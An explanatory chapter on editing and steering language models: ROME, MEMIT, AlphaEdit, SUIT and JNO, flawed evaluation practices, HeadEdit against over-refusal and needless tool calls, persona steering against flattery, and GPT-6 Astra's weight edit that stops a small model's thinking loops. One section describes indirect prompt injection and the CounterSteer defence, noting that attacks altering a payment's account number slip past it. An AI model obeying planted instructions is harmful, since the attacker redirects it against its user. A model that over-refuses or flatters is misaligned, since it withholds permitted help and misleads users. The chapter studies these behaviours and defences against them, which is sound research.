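ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the last matrix in one MLP layer. It treats this matrix, $W$, as a memory that maps a key $k$ to a value $v$:

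$$Wk = v$$

This is the earlier MLP formula in another notation. The key is the list of neuron activations $s_j$ at one word position, and the columns of $W$ are the vectors $v_j$ that the neurons add to the residual stream. ROME uses the key at the last token of the subject's name, where models gather much of their information about the subject. The key therefore represents the subject, and the value contains facts about it.

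Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, use the example of changing Chrome's developer from Google to Apple. To get the key $k^*$ for Chrome, ROME runs the model on the name after several opening phrases and averages the activations at the name's last token. To get the new value $v^*$, it adjusts the output at that position by gradient descent until the model completes "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple".

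Many matrices would send $k^*$ to $v^*$. ROME chooses the one that changes the outputs for other keys least. If $k_1, k_2, \dots$ are keys collected from ordinary text, it looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta k_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W + \Delta)k^* = v^*$$

and the solution gives the edited matrix

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

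Here $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$ records how strongly ordinary keys use each direction, $C^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The difference $v^* - Wk^*$ is the change that the output for $k^*$ needs. Multiplying by some other key $k$ shows what the edit does to it:

$$W'k = Wk + (v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

When $k = k^*$, the fraction is 1 and the output is exactly the new value. When a key has no overlap with $k^*$, as measured by $C^{-1}$, the fraction is 0 and the output for that key doesn't change. For any other key, the output changes in proportion to the key's overlap with $k^*$. A reworded question about Chrome produces nearly the same key, so it gets nearly the whole edit, but a question about a similar browser may also get part of it.

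The key also contains no information about which fact is being requested, because in a model that reads from left to right, the activations at "Chrome" can't depend on the words after it. "Chrome was developed by" and "Chrome was first released in" therefore get the same altered vector, and the later layers have to change the answer to the first without changing the answer to the second.

### The edit in two dimensions

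A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the memory returns every key unchanged, and suppose we want the key $k^* = (1, 0)$ to give $v^* = (0, 1)$. The output needs to change by $(-1, 1)$, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

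The key $(0, 1)$ is at right angles to $k^*$, so its output is still $(0, 1)$. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with $k^*$ by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change, and its output moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. If that key belonged to another of Alder's products, the edit would also change the model's output about that product.

### MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SUIT

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of $K$ are the keys to edit and the columns of $R$ are the changes their outputs need, the update to a layer is

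$$\Delta = RK^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C$ now includes a weight that sets how strongly to protect existing outputs. MEMIT doesn't force every new value to come out exactly, as ROME does. It balances errors on the new facts against disturbance to everything else. With a single fact, the formula is ROME's with 1 added to the denominator.

AlphaEdit, from Fang and colleagues in 2024, protects existing knowledge more strictly. It computes a projection $P$ that removes the directions occupied by the keys of facts it should preserve, and uses

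$$\Delta = RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits and $I$, the identity matrix, keeps the update small. A protected key $k_0$ has $Pk_0 = 0$, and the update leaves its output alone.

In the toy case, suppose we protect $(0.6, 0.8)$ by allowing only changes along directions orthogonal to it. In two dimensions there is just one such direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$. Scaling it so that $k^*$ still gets the full change produces

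$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$ as intended, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ keeps its original output. But protecting $(0.6, 0.8)$ has shifted the disturbance to $(0, 1)$, an unprotected key that the first edit left unchanged and that now gives $(0.75, 0.25)$.

This example simplifies AlphaEdit. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for an edit that disturbs little, and AlphaEdit estimates the protected directions from a large sample of keys. The $I$ in its formula also penalises large updates, so the toy key would get only $0.64/1.64$, or 39%, of the intended change, although a key ten times as long would get 98%.

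Park and colleagues argue that the key itself needs more attention than it gets in either method. Part of every key is common to thousands of subjects, for example because they are all proper nouns, and an edit that acts on the common part affects all of them. SUIT collects the keys of 10,000 subjects, finds the main directions they share, and subtracts those directions from $k^*$. It also limits the change in the value to two directions, one mainly to make the new answer more likely and one mainly to make the old answer less likely. In their tests on questions about neighbouring subjects, the common part accounted for 81% of AlphaEdit's effect in the first edited layer and 2% of SUIT's.

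### Tests that flatter edits

Edits usually look very successful in published results, but part of that success comes from how researchers mark the answers. The usual test on CounterFact, the dataset of facts paired with false answers, asks only whether the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The model can pass without producing either. A stricter test asks whether the model actually outputs the new answer. Park and colleagues applied both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits, and also checked neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same:

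| Method | New answer more likely than old | New answer produced | Neighbouring fact: right answer more likely | Neighbouring fact: right answer produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 67.1% | 0.0% | 49.4% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 90.8% | 76.2% | 71.1% | 28.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.7% | 97.3% | 72.7% | 31.0% |
| SUIT | 100.0% | 99.7% | 84.4% | 74.2% |

ROME's row shows that the first test is easy to pass. A thousand successive edits ruined the model so badly that it produced no right answers, yet it still passed this test two thirds of the time. The test only requires ranking two answers, so a model that outputs noise should pass about half the time.

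The lenient test overstates AlphaEdit's performance only slightly on the edited facts but much more on the neighbouring ones. By that test, AlphaEdit spared nearly three quarters of the neighbouring facts, but the model could still produce fewer than a third of them. SUIT's advantage is therefore mostly that it causes fewer side effects, although Park and colleagues designed SUIT and chose its settings on CounterFact.

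*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) criticises another common practice, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct beginning of the answer while marking the rest. If the expected answer is "Beijing Nanyuan Airport" and the evaluator supplies the first two words, nearly any model will add the third. When Park and colleagues gave credit for each token separately in this way on zsRE, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 scored 35.9% before any editing, though it rarely produced the expected answers by itself.

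Edits carry over to new wording fairly well, even under strict scoring. After the same 1,000 edits, Llama 3 produced the new answer to paraphrased questions 74.0% of the time with MEMIT, 88.7% with AlphaEdit and 90.3% with SUIT. But CounterFact's paraphrases still name the subject and ask for the same fact, so the key remains much the same.

### When the old answer comes back

An edited model can give the new answer when a question is reworded but return to the old answer when other text comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one example, they used ROME to change Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer about the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but with Biden's if a question mentioning Biden came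 first.

Llama 3 often returned to the old answer when the preceding text mentioned it, even after edits that had worked perfectly by the lenient test. Across three kinds of preceding text, this happened in 38% to 62% of cases after ROME edits, 37% to 53% after MEMIT and 35% to 73% after AlphaEdit.

These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see the old answer, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where it had already come back after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (a method that trains a second network to write the weight changes). They did not use AlphaEdit to select cases, so its high rates can't result from choosing cases where it had failed, but the cases may be hard for any method. Park and colleagues report much better results on CHED, a dataset that puts related sentences in front of CounterFact prompts. When those sentences were about the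 old answer, MEMIT scored 73.6%, AlphaEdit 88.6% and SUIT 92.0%.

To find out how the old answer returns, Xie and colleagues copied activations from runs with the preceding text into runs without it. In the early layers, the text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token but did little to strengthen the old one there. In later layers, certain attention heads added the old answer at the prompt's last token. Silencing the most active of these heads in the ROME-edited Llama 3 cut the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's probability only from 16.5% to 20.7%. ROME edits an MLP matrix and does not change these heads.

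Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads hold the original knowledge. But some of the effect may be plain copying, because the old answer appears in the text and attention heads are good at repeating earlier text. Putting a third, unrelated answer in the text would help distinguish these explanations. The distinction hardly matters for Alder, because either way a customer who writes "I thought Birch built you, is that true?" supplies the kind of context in which an edit is most likely to fail.

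### Facts that should change with the edit

RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests ripple effects, such as the new head office that should follow when Alder's model names a new maker. Park and colleagues made 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects and tested each one on the benchmark's six kinds of question:

| What the question tests | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
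|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that follows logically from the edit | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| A fact reached through the new answer | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| The edited fact, reached through another subject | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The edited fact, with the subject under another name | 13.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Other correct answers that should remain | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Other facts about the same subject | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

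To answer "Where is the head office of the company that made this assistant?", the model must use the new answer to find another fact. The third row covers questions such as "Who made the assistant that won last year's prize?", which identify the subject without naming it. All three methods failed on every one of these, probably because the edit depends on a key formed at the subject's name, and a question without the name may not produce that key in the edited layers.

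The scores of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that some categories had few questions, and MEMIT's column looks unreliable. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also tested MEMIT on RippleEdits, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and MEMIT scored 75.7% when the subject appeared under another name. But the two studies had similar results for facts that follow logically from the edit, with MEMIT scoring 18.8% in one and 18.6% in the other. Ordinary further training did little better in *ChainEdit*, scoring 19.2%, or 23.7% with LoRA, so the difficulty isn't specific to methods that choose where to edit.

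An edited model can have both the new fact and the connecting fact it needs and still fail to combine them. To work out which city a graduate of some university studied in, for example, it needs the university's location. RippleEdits takes such connecting facts from an outside database, which may not match what the model has learned. Dong and colleagues removed the questions whose connecting facts the model lacked. The score for MEMIT-Merge, an improved version of MEMIT, on facts that follow logically from the edit barely changed, from 19.3% to 19.5%.

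It did better when the prompt included the connecting fact. The score for logical consequences rose to 33.1%, and the score for questions that chain facts together rose from 33.2% to 68.4%. An edited model can therefore reason with the new fact when the prompt states the other premise, so a company that can add documents to the prompt may get more from an edit than these benchmarks suggest.

Questions that combine several facts are even harder. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 of them, such as "In which locations were both the movie Christine and Pacific Heights filmed?" The answer is the overlap between the two films' lists of locations. If an edit adds San Francisco to the first list, and it is already on the second, the model has to add it to its answer and keep Los Angeles, which was already right.

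After a single edit to Qwen2.5-7B, ROME reached 24.0% accuracy and MEMIT 28.6%, but after 3,000 edits both were below 2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT's accuracy was 19.1% after one edit and 17.1% after 3,000. This accuracy is the average of two scores, one for answers the edits should have changed and one for answers they shouldn't have. The model gave only about 5% of the newly correct answers throughout, and most of its score came from the answers that shouldn't have changed. The average may therefore have stayed stable only because the edits had little influence on these questions.

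High scores on this benchmark can also be misleading. Cheng and colleagues looked at why MEMIT did surprisingly well on the small Qwen2.5-3B and found that the edited model tended to repeat the new fact when asked any related question. The benchmark counts this as a success whenever the correct answer includes the new fact. Small models may also struggle with these questions before any edit, so the edit may not have caused every wrong answer.

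### Editing the consequences as well

If a model doesn't infer the consequences of an edit, those consequences can be added as further edits. ChainEdit, a method by Dong and colleagues, does this with rules mined from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One rule is that a person's mother is usually the spouse of the person's father. To change Alice's father to Carol, ChainEdit asks the model who Carol's spouse is, gets "Mary", and then edits the model to make Carol Alice's father and Mary her mother. The researchers mined 3,120 candidate rules and kept about 180 after a language model judged which ones generally hold.

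With these extra edits, MEMIT's score on logical consequences in Llama 3 rose from 18.6% to 58.7%, but its success on the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. Success fell because edits about the same subject, such as Alice's father and Alice's mother, have nearly the same key, and no matrix can map one key to two different values. MEMIT-Merge, which was designed for edits that share a subject, kept the success rate at 98.2% and raised the score on consequences to 61.5%.

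The improvement is large, but it probably overstates how well the method would work on unfamiliar kinds of facts, because Dong and colleagues mined rules for the kinds of relation that RippleEdits tests. The rules also don't always determine which related fact should change. If an edit makes two people siblings, for example, either one's father may be the father of both. Dong and colleagues warn that as the set of rules grows, each edit could trigger a rapidly growing number of further edits.

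A more recent method plans the facts to change and the facts to protect together. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, first examined where five existing methods failed on GPT-J. On average, 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same were lost, and the losses were greater where the keys of those facts lay close together. Their own method, JNO, chooses the new values $v_i$ for the edited fact and its related facts by minimising

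$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

where $o_i^*$ is the answer that fact $i$ should have. The first term makes each new answer likely. The second keeps changes small, especially when $d_i$ is large, which means that the key $k_i$ points in nearly the same direction as the key of some protected fact. In the third, $s_{ij}$ grows as two keys get closer together. It discourages very different values for similar keys, because only a large change to the matrix could produce them. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

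JNO then checks the plan before changing the weights. If the planned values don't make the main answer likely enough, or fail for more than one of the related facts, it skips the edit. It skipped 3.7% of the requests in RippleEdits, and the results count these as failures. In Llama 3, JNO scored 72.1% on logical consequences, compared with 63.1% for the best of nine other methods, and 72.4% on leaving other facts about the subject unchanged, compared with 58.7%. It scored 96.2% on the edited facts themselves, about 3 points below the best method.

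These scores aren't comparable with Park and colleagues' or Dong and colleagues', because Huang and colleagues let every method edit the related facts too. That is why even plain MEMIT scored 58.3% on consequences. More than a quarter of the logical consequences are still wrong, as are 42% of the answers to questions that require chaining facts together.

Both repairs need a correct list of consequences. Huang and colleagues checked 200 of their automatically built lists for RippleEdits and found that 92.5% were free of mistakes. For zsRE, 87.0% were. A consequence missing from the list gets no edit of its own. Alder's researchers could add the head office and the product range, but a customer may ask about another fact that depends on the maker's name and that none of them thought of.

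### Editing a behaviour through pairs of answers

A habit such as refusing too often has no subject to supply a key, so *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) works at the model's output instead, using the word-score matrix $W_U$.

The researchers start with prompts that the model gets wrong and pair each bad answer with a good one. For over-refusal, the bad answer is the model's refusal of a harmless request, and the good one is a proper reply. For needless tool use, the bad answer is a tool call (a request to run an outside program) on a question the model can answer correctly without one.

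The method then runs the model on both answers and records the final vector, averaged over several tokens for some tasks. Subtracting the good answer's vector from the bad one's gives a difference for each pair. A singular value decomposition finds the few directions along which these differences vary most, at most eight of them, and these become the columns of a matrix $V$. When the model is about to answer a new prompt, HeadEdit changes its final vector $h$ so that the word scores become

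$$W_U(I - \alpha VV^\top)h$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the part of $h$ that lies along these directions, a smaller $\alpha$ weakens it, and a larger one reverses it. The correction depends on the prompt because $h$ does.

One can read the formula as an edit of the matrix, $W_U(I - \alpha VV^\top)$, but HeadEdit applies it only while the model chooses the first token of its answer. Like steering, it leaves the stored weights unchanged. One token can be enough, probably because much of refusal training also acts on the opening words.

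The table gives results before and after the edit for three small open models. A good edit should raise the values in the first column and lower those in the third, without lowering the other two columns.

| Model | Answers harmless requests | Refuses unsafe requests | Calls a tool needlessly | Calls a tool when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.3% → 72.2% | 70.5% → 70.5% | 97.8% → 52.9% | 99.7% → 80.9% |
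| Gemma-3-4B | 63.4% → 69.5% | 72.7% → 72.7% | 32.2% → 18.8% | 42.2% → 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.8% → 93.1% | 68.2% → 68.2% | 100.0% → 68.3% | 98.3% → 86.6% |

The over-refusal result is more impressive than the tool-use result, because the models answered more harmless requests and refused unsafe ones exactly as often as before. In the tool-use test, Qwen3-4B stopped making nearly half of its needless calls but also missed about a fifth of the necessary ones. Its decisions were still right more often overall (66.1%, up from 57.0%). HeadEdit also made all three models somewhat better at sticking to a correct answer when a user challenged it.

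He and colleagues think the models already have the information they need but fail to act on it. Similarly, harmful and harmless requests stay distinguishable inside models that have stopped refusing. Qwen3-4B called a tool on nearly every question, yet a probe on its final vector distinguished the questions that needed one with an AUROC of 0.939, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If this is typical, correcting a habit may require less new information than correcting a fact.

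The method also needs no gradient training, adds almost nothing to the time an answer takes, and began to reduce over-refusal in Qwen3-4B after 50 pairs. It mostly had little effect on general ability, although the edit against giving in to users lowered Qwen3-4B's score on a set of competition maths problems by 5.2%. For over-refusal and tool use, the main tests used new prompts from the same benchmarks as the pairs, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar wording than the paraphrase and ripple tests are for facts.

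To test whether the edits still work after a model changes, He and colleagues trained each model further on the same pairs with DPO, then applied the old directions and settings without adjusting them. The edit improved accuracy in six of nine combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other three. The worst side effect was in Qwen3-4B, where the over-refusal edit raised the share of harmless requests answered from 67.9% to 71.0% but also raised compliance with unsafe requests from 25.0% to 38.6%. Before the extra training, the same edit had not changed compliance with unsafe requests.

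## How does steering correct a behaviour, and when does it fail?

Like HeadEdit, steering starts from examples with and without the unwanted behaviour. But it usually acts earlier in the network, and on many tokens instead of one, so it can affect how the model works out an answer as well as how it begins one.

### Making a steering vector and applying it

Suppose users complain that Alder's model flatters them. Alder's researchers could collect flattering answers and plain answers to the same questions, run the model on both sets, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

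$$v = \bar h_{\text{flattering}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}}$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies from question to question, such as the topic. It doesn't cancel anything that regularly accompanies flattery, so if flattering answers also tend to be longer, $v$ will partly be a direction for length. To reduce flattery, the researchers replace $h$ with $h' = h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, using a negative strength $\alpha$. They usually have to find a good layer and strength by trial and error.

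This adds the same amount to every activation, whether or not the model is flattering anyone. Projection instead removes however much of the direction is present. If $u$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

Say the activations have only two numbers, and average $(5, 6)$ in flattering answers and $(2, 2)$ in plain ones. Then $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new activation $h = (4, 3)$ contains $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$ units of the direction, so

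$$h' = (4, 3) - 4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, -0.84)$$

and $u^\top h'$ is zero.

The average plain answer has 2.8 units of this direction and the average flattering one has 7.8. Projection sets both to 0, so it changes even answers that had nothing wrong with them. Subtracting $v$ brings the average flattering answer down to a normal 2.8 but pushes the average plain one to $-2.2$. Alder could also cap the amount at 2.8, which would leave the average plain answer unchanged.

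Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer2Edit* that many behaviours depend on a small and varied set of components, so pushing the whole activation strongly in one fixed direction reduces general ability more than necessary. Their method uses the steering vector to identify which components to edit, then changes those components' weights. Researchers may not need contrasting examples to steer a model. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used those neurons' output vectors to steer open models about as well as trained methods did.

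### A steering defence under attack

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the web pages, emails or files that an AI agent reads for a user. To stop agents from obeying them, *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) builds a direction from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the model followed the planted instruction. It subtracts this direction from the model's activations at every token that a tool returns, but not at the user's own words. The subtraction is always on, so unlike a filter, it has no detector for attackers to fool.

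Russinovich tested the defence on five open models with 8 to 106 billion weights. Attacks not used to build the defence succeeded 21% to 100% of the time without it, depending on the model, and 0% to 17% with it. The models kept 93% to 100% of their usefulness on harmless tasks, but lost more on tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. An attacker who adapted to the defence did better. On the two models Russinovich studied most closely, this attacker succeeded about 70% of the time without the defence and roughly a quarter as often with it. None of 2,052 attacks written by people worked, but these were replayed without being adapted to the defence, so the adaptive test is more informative.

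The defence was much weaker against attacks that change one detail of a legitimate action, such as the account number in a payment the user asked for. Probes could detect the model's decision to use the attacker's detail only as the model wrote it, and steering didn't remove it. Steering can therefore work well against one form of an attack and poorly against another, even though both come from the same planted text. It also requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents its model can't add it.

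### Steering during training

Steering a finished model means pushing its activations in every conversation from then on. A developer who knows that some training data might teach a bad habit can try to stop the model from learning it through preventative steering, which adds the persona vector of the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. A persona vector is the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. The term comes from a 2025 paper that built such vectors for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) covers them under character training, the work of giving a model a particular personality.

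Adding flattery to stop a model from becoming a flatterer sounds perverse, but a one-number model explains why it can work. Let $c$ be the amount of the flattery direction that the model's own weights produce, $a$ the amount that the developer adds, and $t$ the amount that fits the training data best. Suppose training minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + a - t)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dc} = c + a - t$$

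and that $c$ starts at 0 and $t$ is 5. With no steering, training raises $c$ until it reaches 5. With $a = 5$, the gradient is zero from the start because the added vector already supplies all the flattery that the data call for. The weights have no reason to change, and when the developer stops adding the vector, the model flatters no more than it did before.

The method can fail if $a$ is too small or too large. With $a = 3$ the model still learns 2 units of flattery, and with $a = 8$ it learns $-3$ and may become needlessly harsh. Subtracting the direction during training makes the model learn more flattery, even though subtraction seems more natural. With $a = -5$, training compensates by raising $c$ to 10.

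In this toy model, a developer could get the same final result as preventative steering by letting $c$ rise to 5 and then subtracting 5 whenever the model runs. In a real model, subtracting at run time leaves the habit in the weights and gives the later layers activations that didn't occur in training. Preventative steering lets the developer release an ordinary model file, but the later layers have trained with a push that is absent after release, which could have side effects. A real model can also learn flattery through a direction other than the one the developer added.

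Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the unwanted directions during training instead of adding them. It projects them out of the activations, so whatever the earlier layers write along those directions has no effect on the loss, and training does not push those layers to write more of it. In the toy model, $c$ disappears from the formula for $L$ and stays at 0.

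Ablation removes the model's means of flattering, but training still rewards flattery. If the training data can't be fitted without it, training will push the model to produce it another way. Preventative steering avoids this by supplying the flattery itself. Ablation makes more sense when the data support both a good lesson and a bad one. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Casademunt and colleagues found that ablating the relevant directions during this training made malicious answers much rarer, while the models still learned the coding task.

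### Code that the model knows is insecure

Language models often write code with well-known security holes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (Sandoval, 2026) describes a project in which models could explain the exact vulnerability they had just written, so the cause wasn't missing knowledge. Steering would be of little use if it were, because it can strengthen what a model already represents but can't add what the model never learned. The researchers found information about security in the activations from the early layers onward, but it had no effect until the final layer, where the pressure to produce well-formatted output overrode it.

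Sandoval and his co-authors then made a steering vector for each type of vulnerability and applied it at the layer where the security information was outweighed. This cut insecure code by up to 74%, with no fine-tuning and almost no extra computation.

That is a good result for a fix that takes little effort, but 74% is the best case. If 100 programs in every 1,000 had a given flaw, 26 would still have it after steering. Each flaw also needs its own vector, so a flaw nobody prepared for goes uncorrected. And a competition that researchers observe at the final layer may have begun earlier, as it may have in the refusal experiments that restored final-layer activations. Sandoval expects that many unsafe behaviours won't depend on a single layer, and warns that steering can drift or that people can evade it.

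The diagnosis may be more useful than the steering vectors. If a model can detect its own mistakes when asked, Alder could have it review each program before the user sees it. This output filter would need a second pass through the code but no access to the activations, and it could cover every flaw the model can detect.

### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a smaller model

In November 2026 an AI system found and made a correction of this kind with little human help. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at maths without training it (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra could inspect the weights in Python and run the model 50 times, each time on a batch of problems or texts it chose.

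Qwen3.5-0.8B is prone to thinking loops, in which it repeats the same few lines instead of finishing its reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* how Astra dealt with this. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each, averaged the activations over each group, and took the difference. The loop direction $u$ is this difference scaled to length 1. So far, the method is the same one Alder would use for flattery.

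Astra then changed weights instead of activations. For each column $v_j$ of an MLP's last matrix, $u^\top v_j$ is how far neuron $j$ pushes the model towards looping. The edit replaces

$$v_j \;\to\; v_j - \alpha\,(u^\top v_j)\,u$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the neuron no longer writes anything along $u$. At $\alpha = 6$, a neuron that used to add 1 unit of looping subtracts 5. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

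| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No edit | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every neuron, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every neuron, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every neuron, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

Each version ran on a different batch of problems, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. The random-direction control indicates that the improvement came from this particular direction and not from disturbing the model in general. Astra chose the last version, which edits the 128 neurons that wrote most along $u$ in looping text. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

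The edit raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its scores also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Since Astra had worked only on maths, the IFEval result is good evidence that the edit acted on a cause shared by the maths and instruction-following failures.

But the model didn't learn any mathematics. After the edit, 33% of the MATH-500 answers still ran into the token limit, so roughly 72% of the answers that finished were right ($48.1 / 66.9$). Before the edit, hardly any finished. Astra raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Astra had only one attempt at each budget of model runs and that a larger budget didn't always help. Astra raised the IFEval score to 49.0% with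 10 runs, but only to 39.9% with 25. Maier also notes that Takehi and colleagues didn't try simpler ways to stop loops, such as changing how the model samples its words.

Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the best attempt at the repair took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage, and 80 runs of Python code. According to Barry, Astra found the loop direction in 15 minutes and spent about 8 hours deciding which neurons to change and by how much.

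### How weight edits and steering are related

Takehi and colleagues presented the repair as a sign that language models will soon optimise other models' weights by reasoning about them. Goedecke replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that Astra had followed a known steering recipe, much as a competent human researcher would have. Wang, Hsu and colleagues made the same point mathematically in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), describing the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering.

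The equivalence takes only a line or two. Every edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector $u$, so the change to the whole matrix is

$$\Delta W = u\,g^\top, \qquad g_j = -\alpha\, u^\top v_j$$

with $g_j = 0$ for the neurons that Astra left alone. If $s$ is the list of neuron activations at some token, the edited layer adds an extra

$$\Delta W s = (g^\top s)\,u$$

to the residual stream. This is a steering vector, $u$, with a strength, $g^\top s$, that the model computes afresh at each token. If $g^\top s$ is $-4$ in the middle of a loop and $-0.1$ in productive reasoning, the edit pushes hard against the loop and hardly touches the rest. Ordinary steering would use the same strength for both.

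ROME's edit has the same form, and its strength depends on how much the current key overlaps with the edited key. A constant push can also be stored in the model file, as a constant term added to a layer's output. So the same correction can often be made either by editing weights or by steering. The choice affects who receives the correction, because a weight edit is copied along with the file, but it needn't affect what the correction does. Some steering is harder to convert into a weight edit. CounterSteer's push, for example, depends on whether a token came from a tool, and that information is held in the software around the model.

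Once the edit is written this way, choosing $g$ is an ordinary optimisation problem, and Barry solved it without a language model. He collected activations $s_t$ from the model's own looping and productive reasoning and looked for the smallest adequate change:

$$\min_g \sum_j |g_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^\top s_t \le -\delta \ \text{(looping)}, \qquad |g^\top s_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive)}$$

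The first condition requires a push of at least $\delta$ away from looping, and the second keeps the push on productive text below $\varepsilon$. No $g$ meets every condition, so the method adds a penalty for each violation. A solver took about a minute to find an edit, which changed 8 neurons per layer instead of 64. In Barry's tests, the model solved 51.7% of MATH-500 with this edit and 50.9% with Astra's. He also reports that a plain steering vector has the same effect.

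Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by training the equivalent of $g$ while keeping the direction fixed. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. The advantage was smaller in Barry's tests, where a direction from the model's own reasoning reached 47.8% on MATH-500 and did slightly better than Astra's on IFEval. Either way, Astra used a familiar method but chose good examples and searched thoroughly, which are useful skills in an automated repairer.

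Not every weight edit reduces to one direction at one layer. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. If their weights are $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$, the edited model is

$$\theta' = \theta + \beta(\theta_+ - \theta_-)$$

with a negative $\beta$ to weaken the behaviour. This can change many weights at once. In tests that included flattery, it often controlled behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than activation steering did before general ability declined. It costs two small training runs, which a developer worried about new wording may think worthwhile.

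### When an instruction works better

Alder could also just tell its model not to flatter anyone, in the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared this approach, prompting, with fine-tuning and steering. Gemma 2 models had to bring a given concept into their answers while still following the user's request in fluent text. Prompting did best, fine-tuning came second, and most steering methods did worse than both, including those that used sparse autoencoders.

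This is a strong reason to try an instruction first. It is weaker evidence about repairs, because a prompt can easily describe a concept to bring into an answer, but it isn't clear that a model can stop a thinking loop on request. Other text can also undermine a prompt. The planted instructions that CounterSteer guards against succeed by competing with the agent's existing instructions.

### When the strength changes the meaning

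Steering assumes that a direction represents a concept and that adding more of the direction produces more of the concept. Astra's early tests fit this assumption, since the model solved more problems with each increase in $\alpha$ from 1 to 3. But in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third.

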